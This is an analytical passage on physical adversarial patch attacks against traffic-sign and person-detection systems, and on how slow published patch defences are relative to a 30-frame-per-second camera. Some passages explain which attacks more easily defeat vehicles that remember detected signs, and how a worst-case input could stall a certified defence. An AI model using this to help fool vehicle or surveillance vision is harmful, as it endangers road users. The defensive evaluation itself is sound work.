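A commercial product may process a detection further before acting on it, so fooling its object detector in one frame may not be enough. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of certain systems, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

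Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the system stores signs it has already detected. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to keep working as the car approaches, because a single correct detection may be enough for the sign to be stored. An attack that creates a false sign may only need to work once.

Suppose the system processes 30 frames as it approaches a sign, and an attack hides the sign in each frame with a probability of 95%. If the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. An attack that creates a false sign in only 5% of frames would succeed at least once with a probability of about 79%. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, so the actual difference would usually be smaller. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the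 success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more, and that success rates measured on the model alone can be wrong by about 50 points for the whole system.

The same reasoning applies to defences. A region detector may need to uncover the sign in only a few frames to stop a hiding attack, but it may have to catch the patch in every frame to stop an appearing attack. An average score over separate images doesn't capture this difference.

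No maker of a commercial vision system appears to have disclosed using a region detector in its product. The low success rates on commercial vehicles aren't evidence of one, since memory could explain much of the result without any patch defence. The problem of moving from the laboratory to the street extends beyond traffic signs. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports that researchers who tested 31 million patterns against surveillance AI found "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

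### Time per image

Zheng and colleagues also timed the nine uncertified defences in their benchmark. The last column shows how many new frames a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce in that time, calculated by dividing each time by 33.3 ms.

| Defence | Time per image | New frames in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Segment and Complete* | 44 ms | 1.3 |
| Adyolo | 62 ms | 1.9 |
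| NutNet | 71 ms | 2.1 |
| Z-Mask | 417 ms | 12.5 |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 13.8 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 832 ms | 25 |
| Jedi | 3,419 ms | 103 |
| DIFFender | 12,240 ms | 367 |
| PAD | 32,100 ms | 963 |

None of the defences finishes within 33 ms, the length of one frame. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers one metre in that time, so the last column is also the distance in metres it would travel before the defence finished, which is just over a metre for *Segment and Complete* and almost a kilometre for PAD.

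Better hardware could make the three fastest methods fast enough. *Segment and Complete* would have to run about a third faster, and NutNet a little over twice as fast. NutNet looks like the better choice of the two, because it takes only 27 ms longer and had a much higher average AP in the digital tests. PAD, which in the benchmark used a large version of the Segment Anything Model to outline objects, would need to run almost a thousand times faster.

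Several processors could handle more frames per second, but each result would take just as long to arrive. With two processors taking alternate frames, *Segment and Complete* could keep up with the camera, but every result would still be 44 ms old.

Some of these times probably depend more on the code than on the method. Local gradients smoothing does only simple arithmetic on each pixel, so there is no obvious reason for it to take 12 times as long as a neural network like NutNet. Adyolo might also add less time in its intended form, where one YOLO network finds both people and patches. Zheng and colleagues instead turned its patch detections into masks and filled in the masked areas, to compare it fairly with the other defences.

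A defender can save some time on the repair by filling the region with a plain colour. Zheng and colleagues found that black worked better than grey, and that the benefit of slower filling methods varied between defences. SATED uses an image generator, which is one of the slower methods. Jing and colleagues ran it on two high-end graphics cards but did not report the time per image.

### PatchBlock on small devices

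Cameras and robots often have much weaker processors than those in a research laboratory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' defence, PatchBlock, looks for statistically unusual windows in an image. They designed it to run on a device's main processor while the graphics processor runs the protected model. They timed it on a laptop and on two Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The table gives times for the classifier ResNet-50 and for person detection on the INRIA images.

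| Device | ResNet-50 alone | PatchBlock for ResNet-50 | PatchBlock for person detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop | 18 ms | 74 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 61 ms | 204 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 72 ms | 318 ms | 1,384 ms |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe these speeds as suitable for real-time use, but none is close to 33 ms. Running the two processors in parallel helps only partly, because the slower step limits the frame rate. On the Orin Nano, PatchBlock would reduce ResNet-50 from about 14 images a second to about 3. However, ResNet-50 alone misses the 33 ms limit on both boards, so an operator running it on either board has already accepted a lower frame rate.

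PatchBlock still needs less time and energy than some alternatives. In its developers' comparison, it took 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 1.133 seconds for Jedi, and used about a third as much energy. Part of its speed comes from comparing each window only with its neighbours instead of with the whole image. On the laptop, this cut one step of the calculation from about 250 ms to 60 ms, but that step alone still takes almost as long as two video frames.

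The claim that PatchBlock recovers "up to 77%" of accuracy seems to refer to the accuracy reached with the defence, not the share of lost accuracy recovered. On the laptop, a vision transformer scored 83.9% on clean images, 0% under Brown and colleagues' attack and 77.9% with PatchBlock. Person-detection results on INRIA rose from 14.28% to 92.86%, but these figures are almost exactly 2 and 13 out of 14. If the test was that small, it is very weak evidence of how PatchBlock would perform on a busy street.

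### Covering defences and the number of patches

The covering defences for classifiers need many more runs of the model as the number of patches grows. With 36 masks, deciding whether to raise an alarm for one patch takes 37 runs, one for each mask and one for the uncovered image. Two patches take 631 runs, because the masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, and three patches take 7,141. The next table estimates the total time from the laptop's 17.9 ms for one run of ResNet-50.

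| Patches | Runs per image | Estimated time | New frames in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 0.66 seconds | 20 |
| 2 | 631 | 11.3 seconds | 339 |
| 3 | 7,141 | 128 seconds | 3,835 |

A graphics processor can usually process many views faster together than one at a time, so the real times should be shorter. But the system would need to be 20 times faster to protect a camera running at 30 frames per second against even one patch. Stopping at the first disagreement, which is enough to raise the alarm, wouldn't save much time either, because most images are clean, and a clean image with no disagreement needs every run.

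Reducing the number of masks to four cuts the single-patch alarm to five runs, or about 90 ms, which is still almost three frames. *PatchCleanser*'s worst case of 1,296 runs would take about 23 seconds on this laptop, so an attacker who can't change the label might still be able to slow the system down.

Certified defences for object detectors have a similar problem. ObjectSeeker tries every possible patch location, and Zheng and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. They give its scores for one and two patches, but not three.

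### Checking only some frames

An operator can run a slow defence on only some of the frames. With a camera that records 30 frames a second, *Segment and Complete* could check every second frame and NutNet every third, while Z-Mask could check only about two frames a second. Checking some frames might be enough to defeat a hiding attack on a system that remembers traffic signs, because one repaired frame could reveal the sign. It would not stop an appearing attack if the system also acts on the unchecked frames.

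Recorded footage is less demanding, but the slowest methods are still hard to use. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. *Segment and Complete* would take about 80 minutes to process them, NutNet a little over two hours, and PAD 40 days. Even if an investigator checked only one frame from each second of video, PAD would take about 32 hours.
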